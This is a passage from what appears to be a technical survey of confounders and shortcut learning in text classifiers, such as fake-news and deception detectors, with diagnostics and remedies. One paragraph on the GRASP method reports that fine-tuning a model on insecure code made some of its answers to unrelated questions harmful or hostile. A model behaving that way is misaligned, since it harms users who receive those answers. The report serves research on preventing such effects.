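ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the classification cut-off, but a shortcut can still affect it. If a classifier gives all machine-written articles higher fake scores, its overall ROC-AUC will fall when machines start writing more of the real news. Calculating ROC-AUC separately for human-written and machine-written articles helps identify this problem. If both values are high but the overall value is low, the classifier can tell real from fake within each group but gives machine-written articles higher fake scores.

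### Comparison classifiers

Training a second classifier to predict the confounder from the text shows whether a shortcut is available to the label classifier. The tester can then measure how accurate the shortcut would be by giving each text the label that usually goes with its predicted confounder. If these labels are as accurate as the label classifier's, the test set provides no evidence that the label classifier learned anything more. The tester can also compare the two classifiers on texts whose label is not the one that usually goes with their confounder. If the label classifier is right on these texts mainly when the confounder classifier is wrong, there is good reason to suspect that both use the same cue.

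Verma did an extreme version of this check by training only on each article's subject field. The two classes had no subjects in common, so F1 was 1.000. Deleting the field doesn't solve the problem, though, because the text carries much of the same information. Even after Verma removed the 1,000 most influential single words, F1 was 0.926.

Controlling for a spurious correlation can also change which method looks best. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied detectors that use a language model's internal activations to find false or unsupported output. They found that a spurious correlation in a popular dataset largely explained the leading methods' scores. When they controlled for it, those methods did no better than simple linear probes.

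Training the same model on the new dataset gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. The training set should be as large as the original one, with the confounder balanced. If the old classifier scores 45% and the new one 90%, the texts contain enough information to predict the labels. If the new one scores 55%, much of the problem may be that the texts contain too little information, as may be the case in DEFABEL, the corpus of sincere and insincere arguments.

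The ceiling can be too high, because the classifier trained on the new dataset may use shortcuts that exist only there. It can also be too low, because with a better model or more data, a classifier might pick up a signal that this one missed. The ceiling also doesn't rule out a change in what the labels mean, because a classifier can learn the new meaning just as well, and only relabeling tests for that change directly.

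### Editing out a suspected shortcut

The checks so far show that errors occur together with the confounder. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's text-editing method, tests whether a cue causes them and doesn't need a list of suspected cues. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a computer can check. For MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it proposed 625 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty rules, kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected the ten that scored best.

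GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the effect is statistically significant. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered BERT's probability that the second follows from the first by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation words lowered the probability of a contradiction by 8 points.

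Of the ten patterns, the only one that failed the test on BERT had the strongest association with a label. It consists of a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did, but there were only 27 usable pairs of original and edited texts. With so few pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

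Some of the measured effects may not come from shortcuts. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and, by a strict standard, found that five no longer had quite the same label. If a classifier rightly changed its answer on a tenth of the pairs, its average probability would fall by up to 10 points even if it used no shortcut. The edited texts also came from the training data, where a classifier may be unusually confident, so any rewording could lower the probability. Neither problem can be that large for every pattern, because RoBERTa's predictions moved by less than 3 points on some of the same edits. Comparing each edit with an equally large one that leaves the pattern in place would help to show how much of the effect comes from shortcuts.

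The method also found no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews. Removing words such as "excellent" or "terrible" changed the predicted sentiment by less than a point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because such words are part of what sentiment means. The small change doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, because the edited reviews had to remain positive or negative, so they still contained other evidence of sentiment.

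In a set of toxic comments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. These words are a legitimate sign of toxicity, even if BERT relies on them too heavily. Such edits can show what a classifier depends on, but a person has to decide whether it is part of what the classifier is meant to detect.

A full run of UNMASK on MNLI costs about $10 in model fees, but the method covers only patterns that a short rule can describe. This excludes topic and writing style, which are among the most likely shortcuts in news and reviews. UNMASK may also overestimate the effect of a pattern when a text contains several, because the edits remove them together.

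### Suppressing units inside a detector

Researchers can also change the classifier instead of the text. *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Borile and Abrate, 2025) fine-tuned BERT to detect machine-written student essays on two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. It then looked for "confounding neurons", units in the network that respond to the topic rather than to authorship.

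For each topic, they picked five typical words and estimated how much each of the 36,864 units in BERT's feed-forward layers mattered when the model processed those words. They selected units that scored highly in both human-written and machine-written essays, and set their output to zero without retraining the model. The selected units were mostly in the early layers, while those most relevant to detection were almost all in the last layers.

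Suppressing up to 50 units raised accuracy by 2.0 points on essays about other topics, 5.2 points on a collection of questions and answers, and 4.0 points on news, averaged over five runs. The last two gains varied a lot, with standard deviations of almost 3 points. Suppressing random units had little effect, so the gains depended on which units were suppressed.

It is less clear that the gains came from removing a shortcut. A topic that is equally common in human and machine essays is not a confounder, and the method selects units that respond to topic words in both. Suppressing these units may simply make the detector less sensitive to unfamiliar topics. The gains are also in accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so suppression may have shifted the scores without improving how they rank the essays. Borile and Abrate obtained similar gains when they scored units another way and removed about 30%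 of them, which suggests that a few specific units don't fully explain the gains.

The method can also lower accuracy. In one experiment, an algorithm identified the topics, and some of them almost perfectly separated human from machine texts. Suppressing the corresponding units reduced accuracy on new datasets by 4 to 5 points, probably because those units carried information about authorship. Someone using this method should first check that each topic contains both labels, and should choose how many units to suppress using texts outside the final test set.

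### What a fall or a steady score leaves open

A classifier can learn the intended property and still fail when the link between label and confounder changes. In the earlier example with two cues, the best classifier's accuracy dropped to 23% when the link reversed. But the authenticity cue still affected its probabilities, so its ROC-AUC among articles by the same kind of author would be about 0.68, compared with 0.50 for chance. Some of Su and colleagues' news classifiers showed a similar pattern.

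Using the confounder may have been reasonable. Sun and colleagues point out that a patient's age helps in reading an X-ray, because some diseases are more common at certain ages. A classifier that combines age with signs of disease becomes less accurate when the age pattern changes, but it has still learned the signs. To measure how much accuracy depends on such a pattern, they tested classifiers at 21 points between a perfect link between label and confounder in one direction and a perfect link in the other.

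A steady score can be just as misleading. When Verma trained DistilBERT on older articles and tested it on newer ones, its F1 was still 0.992. The publishers' styles differed in the same way in both periods, so the shortcut worked as well as before. Developers often split data by date because it resembles deployment, but this split did not change the main confounder. A score can also stay level if one change offsets another, as when the link weakens but the texts become easier to classify.

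### Bounds for confounders nobody measured

A tester can balance or reweight only the confounders that are in the data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) calculates how much worse a classifier could do because of the others, called omitted variables. These can be outside the text, such as a fact about its author, or in the text but missing from the model's representation of it.

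They start with an estimate of the classifier's average loss on the new dataset, which needs no labels from that dataset. The estimate gives more weight to training texts that resemble the new ones, and combines this with a second model's predictions of the loss. Omitted variables can make the estimate wrong, and the worst case is

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ and ν. σ measures how badly the second model predicts the classifier's loss from the text representation. ν measures how uneven the weights have to be, and it is 1 if no reweighting is needed. The other three describe the omitted variables. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that they would explain, and C_D² is how much they would increase the mean squared weight, as a proportion. ρ is the correlation between their effects on the loss and on the weights. (The paper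 defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the bound requires the correlation itself.)

Suppose the loss is the error rate, its estimate is 20%, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.5. If adding the omitted variables would explain a quarter of the unexplained variation in errors and raise the mean squared weight by a quarter, C_Y and C_D are both 0.5. With ρ at its maximum of 1, the worst-case error rate is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.35, or 35%.

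If any of the three unknown quantities is zero, the omitted variables do no damage. A hidden shortcut that works equally well in the old and new datasets may therefore add nothing to the bound, even if it would make accuracy collapse on another dataset. The bound applies to only one new dataset, so it has to be recalculated for each one.

Values for C_Y, C_D and ρ are hard to choose because the available data don't determine them. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding known features and measuring how strong they would have been as omitted variables. For example, a tester might hide article length and explicitly assume that no unknown confounder is stronger, though that assumption may be wrong.

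If the new dataset has labels, one can measure the actual loss and calculate how strong omitted variables must be to explain the gap between it and the ordinary estimate. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems and two sets of altered versions. The ordinary estimate was too optimistic for both altered sets. The omitted variables had to be much stronger to explain the gap when the changes affected how to solve a problem than when they were superficial.

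In a test closer to the classifiers discussed here, they trained a hate speech classifier on Reddit comments and tested it on comments from Gab, another social media site. Training it to minimise the worst-case loss helped most when the assumed strength, ρ × C_Y × C_D, was about 0.06, and larger values eventually made it worse. For predicting how positive a sentence sounds, the best value was about 0.8. They infer that much less of the shift was hidden in the hate speech data than in the sentence data. This evidence is indirect because the strength that works best in training may differ from the true strength. Both models were also linear and used features based on word lists, so these values may not apply to fine-tuned language models.

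The bound also requires that every kind of text in the new dataset had some chance of appearing in training. If the new dataset contains machine-written real news but the training data could not, no finite weight can correct for the gap and the bound doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the labels have changed their meaning.

Where these conditions hold, a tester can calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to raise the worst-case error rate by a given amount. In the example, σ × ν is 0.6, so a product ρ × C_Y × C_D of about 0.17 would raise that rate from 20% to 30%. If hiding article length alone gives a product of 0.3, an unknown confounder weaker than length could push errors past 30%, so the 20% estimate is not a safe basis for deployment.

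## Training and correcting classifiers for a changed link

The choice of remedy depends mostly on what the developer knows about the confounder. If its value is recorded for every training text, such as the hospital a note came from, the developer can rebalance the data, change the training objective, or correct the predictions afterwards. If it is recorded for only some texts, the developer can still use partial versions of these remedies. If it is not recorded at all, the developer has to use methods that infer it, which need stronger assumptions and have so far helped less.

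### Breaking the link in the training data

The simplest remedy is downsampling, which discards texts from the larger cells until all cells have the same size. In the news example, where the cells hold 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the articles, it keeps 10% from each and throws away 60% of the data. Upsampling keeps everything and repeats texts from the small cells. Both aim at a training set in which label and confounder keep their totals but are independent. This amounts to giving each text the weight

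p(y) × p(z) / p(y,z)

A matched article gets a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and a mismatched one gets 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, so a mismatched article counts four times as much. Upsampling is less reliable with large models, which can memorise a few hundred repeated texts and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

Group-robust training (group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO) tracks the loss in each group and repeatedly increases the weight of the group with the highest loss. Sun and colleagues tried it on two text benchmarks, using the combinations of label and confounder as groups. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the confounder was the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the confounder was whether the comment concerned a minority group. They tuned separately for the two measures, so the two figures for each dataset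 come from different classifiers.

| Training | MultiNLI, worst cell | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst cell | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.60% | 82.70% | 68.16% | 88.00% |
| Group-robust | 76.79% | 81.16% | 79.66% | 84.46% |
| Downsampling | 67.89% | 72.15% | 76.56% | 79.56% |

Downsampling lowered average accuracy on MultiNLI by 10 points and did not improve accuracy in the worst cell. MultiNLI has six cells (three labels, with and without negation), and the smallest one limits how many texts downsampling can keep. Sun and colleagues got worst-cell accuracies of 76.33% and 79.27% with logit adjustment, which uses all the texts and corrects the training objective for the size of each cell.

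Group-robust training needs groups defined by both the label and the confounder. When Tan and colleagues defined groups by the confounder alone, the method did no better than plain training. In their balanced design, a classifier that relies on the source should be about equally accurate on both sources during training, so the method has no worst source to emphasise.

### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta borrowed their correction from causal inference. During training, the classifier receives the confounder as an extra input alongside the text. At test time the confounder is unknown, so the classifier makes one prediction for each possible value and averages them:

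p(y|x) = sum over z of p(y|x,z) × p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of training texts with the value z.

In the earlier example with two cues, the authenticity cue is right 70% of the time, and fakes make up 20% of human-written and 80% of machine-written training articles. If the authenticity cue in a new article points to fake, the probability of fake is 0.37 with the extra input set to "human" and 0.90 with it set to "machine". Half of the training articles are human-written and half are machine-written, so the adjusted probability is the plain average of the two, 0.64. If the cue points to real, the two probabilities of fake are 0.10 and 0.63, and their average is 0.36.

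The classifier's verdict now follows the authenticity cue. Traces of authorship in the text no longer affect the verdict, because the classifier was given the true author during training and the traces added no information. Its accuracy is 70% whatever the link between label and author.

In practice, a classifier attributes the confounder's effect partly to the extra input and partly to the confounder's traces in the text. Landeiro and Culotta therefore multiply the extra input by a constant v, which reduces the regression's penalty for relying on it. When they predicted a Twitter user's city after a large shift in the link between city and gender, accuracy was about 15 points higher with v at 10 than with v below 0.1. To choose v, they resample the training data into many pairs of sets with different links and pick a value that gives a high average F1 with little spread across the pairs.

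The adjustment can also handle two confounders. On Yelp reviews, with the location and type of business as confounders, it raised F1 by up to 15% compared with plain regression and never lowered it by more than 2%. Adjusting for the reviewer's gender, which is hard to infer from these reviews, slightly hurt performance because the extra input made the regression more likely to overfit.

The evidence that the method suits language models is less clear. When Ding and colleagues applied it to frozen Sentence-BERT vectors of clinical notes, AUPRC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 at the largest shift in one direction and fell by 0.01 to 0.02 at the largest shift in the other. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT, the adjusted version scored higher than plain training after the reversal on two datasets and lower on three. On SHAC, the notes about drug abuse, the adjusted version scored 0.52 and plain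 training scored 0.83. Tan and colleagues consider the method unsuited to models in which every parameter changes. Such a model can build traces of the source into its representation of the text, which would explain a lack of improvement but hardly a score close to guessing. They ran the adjustment with default settings and plain training with tuned ones, which may account for part of the gap.

### Counterfactual invariance

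Many remedies aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that a prediction would not change if only the confounder were different. For example, a news article written by a person should get the same score as a machine-written version that makes the same claims. Usually only one version exists, so developers train the classifier to meet a condition that invariance implies and that they can check in ordinary data. The right condition depends on how text and label are related, as Tan and colleagues explain using a theorem from earlier work by Veitch and others.

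Sometimes the label affects the text, as when a reviewer decides to lie and then writes the review. An invariant prediction is then independent of the confounder given the label (f(X) ⊥ Z | Y). The scores of fake reviews have the same distribution for every source, and so do the scores of genuine reviews. Accuracy for each label is therefore the same at every value of the confounder, so overall accuracy does not change when the link does, provided the label totals stay the same.

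In other tasks the text determines the label, as when a reader judges whether a comment is toxic. If a common cause links the label and confounder, and how people selected the texts doesn't contribute to that link, an invariant prediction is independent of the confounder overall (f(X) ⊥ Z). Independence given the label also holds here if changing the confounder doesn't change the label, and if the text adds no information about the label beyond the confounder and the part of the text that the confounder doesn't affect.

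Training for the wrong independence condition can rule out a perfect classifier. In the news example, 80% of machine-written articles and 20% of human-written ones are fake, so a classifier that is always right flags articles at those rates. Its predictions are not independent of whether a machine wrote the article overall, but they are independent of it given the label.

Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. A classifier could detect 80% of human-written fakes and 80% of machine-written fakes, yet still change its prediction for a particular article after a machine rewrote it.

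### A comparison of algorithms on fine-tuned BERT

In May 2026 Tan and colleagues compared 18 training methods under the reversal described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of them, averaged over the three datasets where the confounder is the source and the three where it is another attribute. Each group again appears to be the texts that share one value of the confounder.

| Method | What it does | Source datasets | Attribute datasets |
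|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Minimises average error | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | Discards texts to balance the cells | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | Repeats texts to balance the cells | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | Trains on blends of two texts that share a label or a source | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a balanced subset | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one final classifier is best in every source | 0.59 | 0.42 |
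| MMD | Penalises differences between the sources' representations | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| GroupDRO | Emphasises the source with the highest loss | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| CDANN | Penalises features that reveal the source, given the label | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Balancing the data worked best. LISA and DFR, the only other methods with clear gains, also involve some balancing. Downsampling beat upsampling by 0.01 on the source datasets and by 0.06 on the others, even though it trained on about 40% of the texts. Most methods that try to learn invariant features from unbalanced data scored close to plain training.

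Tan and colleagues may have put those methods at a disadvantage by choosing settings on validation data with the same link between label and confounder as the training data, where relying on the shortcut improves performance. For MMD, they searched penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 and selected 0.1 on five of the six datasets, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a strong penalty would do. MMD also encourages overall independence from the confounder, which conflicts with accuracy when label and confounder are linked. That conflict can't be the whole explanation, though, because CDANN takes the label into account and did no better.

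The paper's appendix reports that, on the reversed source datasets, downsampling raised AUPRC from 0.69 to 0.76 when all the texts were ranked together. Within each source, the average was 0.74 with plain training and 0.73 with downsampling. On the attribute datasets, AUPRC across all texts rose from 0.51 to 0.71, while the average within groups was 0.69 for both methods. Classifiers with plain training evidently ranked texts from the same source about as well as those with balanced training, and their main fault was scoring one source's texts too high and the other's too low.

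The results cover one model, one confounder with two values, and one training link in one direction. Tan and colleagues advise testing both directions, since the pattern may differ. With hundreds of sources, the rarest combination of source and label limits how much data a balanced set can keep. A continuous confounder, such as pollution exposure, has no such combinations to balance, and some of the other methods don't extend to it either.

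### Correcting predictions at test time

If the main fault is a wrong offset for each source, one can correct it without retraining the classifier on new labels. Sun and colleagues train a classifier to predict label and confounder together, so that a news classifier gives one probability per cell. For a new text x, the corrected probability of cell m is proportional to

p(m|x) × π(m) / p(m)

where p(m) is the cell's share in training and π(m) its share among the new texts. Dividing by p(m) takes the old link out of the prediction, and multiplying by π(m) puts the new one in. Here is the calculation for one invented article after the link has reversed:

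| Cell | Classifier's probability | Training share | New share | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, real | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Machine-written, real | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Human-written, fake | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Machine-written, fake | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The probability that the article is fake drops from 0.79 to 0.36, so the verdict changes.

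The method estimates the unknown new shares from unlabeled test texts with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the training shares, calculates the corrected probabilities for every new text, averages them cell by cell, and repeats the calculation with these averages as the new estimate of the shares. In the example with two cues, the matched share starts at 0.80 and the true value is 0.20. The estimate is 0.75 after one round, 0.37 after ten and 0.21 after forty. Each round is only arithmetic on stored probabilities, so running many takes little compute. The number of texts is a bigger constraint, because with 500 new articles chance alone could move the final estimate by 12 points in either direction, and with 64 articles by about 33.

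On chest X-rays and coloured digits, the corrected classifiers beat both plain training and methods that ignore the confounder, except when the link was nearly balanced and there was nothing to gain from using the confounder. The two text benchmarks showed no such benefit. On MultiNLI, the corrected classifiers had an average accuracy of 82.60%, against 82.70% for plain training. On CivilComments, they had 85.03%, against 88.00% for plain training. The cell shares in MultiNLI hardly changed between training and test, which left little to correct. In CivilComments, the largest cell was even larger at test, which favours plain training.

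The correction assumes that each cell contains the same kind of texts in training and at test. If a new generator's articles read like human writing, the method will count them as human-written and estimate the wrong shares. It also needs training texts from every cell that occurs at test and a classifier that can tell the cells apart. The classifier's probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the texts given a probability of 0.8 for a cell belong to it. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, so Sun and colleagues use held-out data to rescale the outputs before correcting them.

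### A confounder recorded for only some texts

A developer who knows the source of a few hundred texts can train a classifier on them to guess the source of the rest. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues filled in missing confounder values this way and reported good results on their benchmarks with up to 90% of the values missing.

Wrong guesses about the confounder make the correction less effective, however. Landeiro and Culotta tested this by adding errors to the recorded gender of Twitter users. With correct records, back-door adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but much of that gain disappeared as the errors increased. It is worth measuring the accuracy of the guessed values on held-out texts, separately for each label, before using them.

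Deep feature reweighting (DFR) fine-tunes the whole model by plain training, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set in which label and confounder are independent, so it requires no guessing. It assumes that plain training learns useful features but weights them badly, which fits the finding that ranking within each source was intact. In the comparison, DFR recovered about 60% of downsampling's gain on the attribute datasets and a little under 40% on the source datasets. The same few texts could also be used as counterexamples during ordinary fine-tuning, as in the feature-strength experiments.

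### Confounders that nobody recorded

Some methods look for mismatched texts among those a classifier gets wrong. Just Train Twice trains a classifier briefly, collects the training texts it misclassifies, and trains again with more weight on them. A classifier that relies on a shortcut should misclassify mismatched texts, so they should make up most of the errors, but hard or mislabeled texts are also included. In the DeconDTN comparison, this method averaged 0.58 on the source datasets and 0.38 on the attribute datasets, practically the same as plain training.

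Causal Fine-Tuning instead looks for the shortcut in the model's representations. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on Amazon and Yelp reviews in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*. They inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" into the texts and linked them to the sentiment label, as if one site's reviews were mostly positive. The link held for 90% of training texts, and they lowered this share in steps to 10% at test.

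The method keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model beside the one it fine-tunes. From each review, it extracts a representation C common to both models, meant to capture stable content. It also extracts Φ, a summary of surface features from the model's lowest layer, where an inserted string is easy to detect. A small network predicts the label from C and Φ together. To make the final prediction, the method keeps the review's C, replaces its Φ with those of other reviews from the same batch, and averages the results. This resembles back-door adjustment, except that it averages over surface features instead of a recorded confounder.

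For this to work, the change between training and test must leave C alone, and surface features must affect the label only through C. The frozen and the fine-tuned model must also differ in how they represent the shortcut. When Yu and colleagues used the same representation for both, the gain vanished. These are the F1 scores for BERT, averaged over five runs:

| Share of test texts that follow the training link | Plain training | Weight averaging | Causal Fine-Tuning |
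|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.39 | 91.26 | 90.59 |
| 50% | 64.75 | 69.63 | 70.08 |
| 10% | 37.78 | 47.41 | 49.22 |

A gain of 11 points at the strongest shift is substantial, but the resulting score of 49.22 is still about what guessing would give. The scores fall on nearly straight lines, so accuracy on reviews that break the link can be estimated at roughly 44%, compared with 31% for plain training. On those reviews, the classifier still follows the inserted string more often than the sentiment.

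Weight averaging, which averages the model's parameters from several points in training and uses no causal assumptions, came within 2 points of Causal Fine-Tuning. In a second test, which linked common words such as "and" and "the" to the label, weight averaging beat Causal Fine-Tuning by 3 to 5 points at the strongest shift. When Yu and colleagues made the inserted signal four or eight times as strong, Causal Fine-Tuning led by 1.3 points or less at that shift. They also found that the advantage over plain training disappeared with enough training data.

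### Removing a shortcut from the weight update

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a method based on how fine-tuning changes the model's weights. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, which learns a small update to each of many weight matrices. It uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the strongest single direction in each update. It then fine-tunes again from the pretrained model, removing the part of every training step that points in that direction. This leaves the pretrained weights unchanged along that direction.

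The strongest direction is the shortcut only if the shortcut pushes the weights the same way for every example, and more strongly than the task does, and the task is varied enough to spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the direction they find matches the true shortcut direction. If the shortcut pushes five times as strongly as the task and the task spreads evenly over 16 directions, the bound for a large training set is 1 − 2/(5 × √16) = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

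In tests on text generation, GRASP reduced unintended effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code had made 4.0% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions misaligned, for example harmful or hostile. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% before. Fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts had raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. GRASP lowered it to 0.397.

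This seems unlikely to carry over to classifiers. Telling real from fake is a single distinction, and learning it may itself produce the strongest direction in the update. GRASP would then block the property the classifier is meant to learn, so a developer would have to check what the direction encodes before removing it. The closest evidence from classifiers comes from DualFilter, a method in the DeconDTN comparison that needs the source to be recorded. It trains one classifier for the label and one for the source, compares which weights changed most in each, and sets selected weights to zero. It averaged 0.58 and 0.41, only slightly more than plain training, which averaged 0.57 and 0.38.

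### Whether to use the confounder or ignore it

Sun and colleagues argue that discarding the confounder wastes information, such as a patient's age when a classifier reads an X-ray. The example with two cues shows how much accuracy is at stake, assuming that the corrected classifier knows the new cell shares:

| Matched share at test | Plain classifier | Authenticity cue only | Corrected at test time |
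|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The corrected classifier is never worse than the one that ignores authorship, and it is 7 points better whenever the link is strong in either direction.

The corrected classifier's errors are distributed very differently, though. When 20% of the articles are matched, it treats signs of machine authorship as signs of real news, so it passes 95% of machine-written fakes as real and flags 95% of human-written real articles as fake. The classifier that relies on authenticity is right 70% of the time in every cell. People who produce fake news or reviews can also switch to machine-written text if they notice that it gets through. The correction will then lag until enough new texts have arrived to re-estimate the shares.

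That makes the confounder more useful in medicine than in detecting deception. Liars can change their behavior to avoid a classifier, but which patients get a disease doesn't change in response to one. Prevalence is also a legitimate part of a diagnosis, whereas an honest reviewer could fairly complain if a classifier rejected their review because other people on the same platform lied. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of such features are problematic or even forbidden, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

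### Choosing a remedy and monitoring the classifier

When the confounder is recorded and every label-confounder cell contains texts, the evidence favours starting with balanced data. A developer can train one classifier on a downsampled set and another with group-robust training over the cells, then compare their accuracy in each cell on held-out texts. Downsampling is a good option when the smallest cell still has several hundred texts. When that cell is much smaller, methods that use all the data are likely to do better, as they did on MultiNLI.

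If a combination of label and confounder has no texts, new ones are needed before any of these methods. Su and colleagues' advice to mix human-written and machine-written news addresses that problem, and naming the intended property in the prompt may help when new texts are unavailable. If nobody recorded the confounder, identifying and recording it will probably help more than using a method for hidden confounders. Weight averaging takes little enough compute to try in any case.

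Before deployment, the developer should store the accuracy in each cell and work out how far the link can move before performance becomes unacceptable. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of matched texts and 40% of mismatched ones, and the service needs at least 70% accuracy overall. The matched share must then be at least 60%, because 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70. On Tan and colleagues' scale, with equal totals, log α can therefore rise from its training value of −0.6 to at most about −0.18.

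Tracking α requires labels, but Sun and colleagues' procedure can estimate the cell shares from unlabeled texts, which gives an early warning. The procedure fails when the texts within the cells change, so the developer should regularly check it against a labeled sample. Estimating a matched share near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 labeled texts, drawn at random from everything that comes in. If reviewers check only the articles that the classifier flagged, they won't see the fakes it missed, and a new kind of fake can spread unnoticed.

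The labeled sample also helps in choosing a fix. If reweighting the stored cell accuracies accounts for the whole fall in accuracy, a correction at test time or a rebalanced training set may be enough. Otherwise the classifier needs new training data. Even a few new labels can help after the link suddenly reverses. On the Canadian parliamentary speeches, Landeiro and Culotta found that back-door adjustment outperformed training on a small balanced subset once they had added 58 examples from the later parliament.
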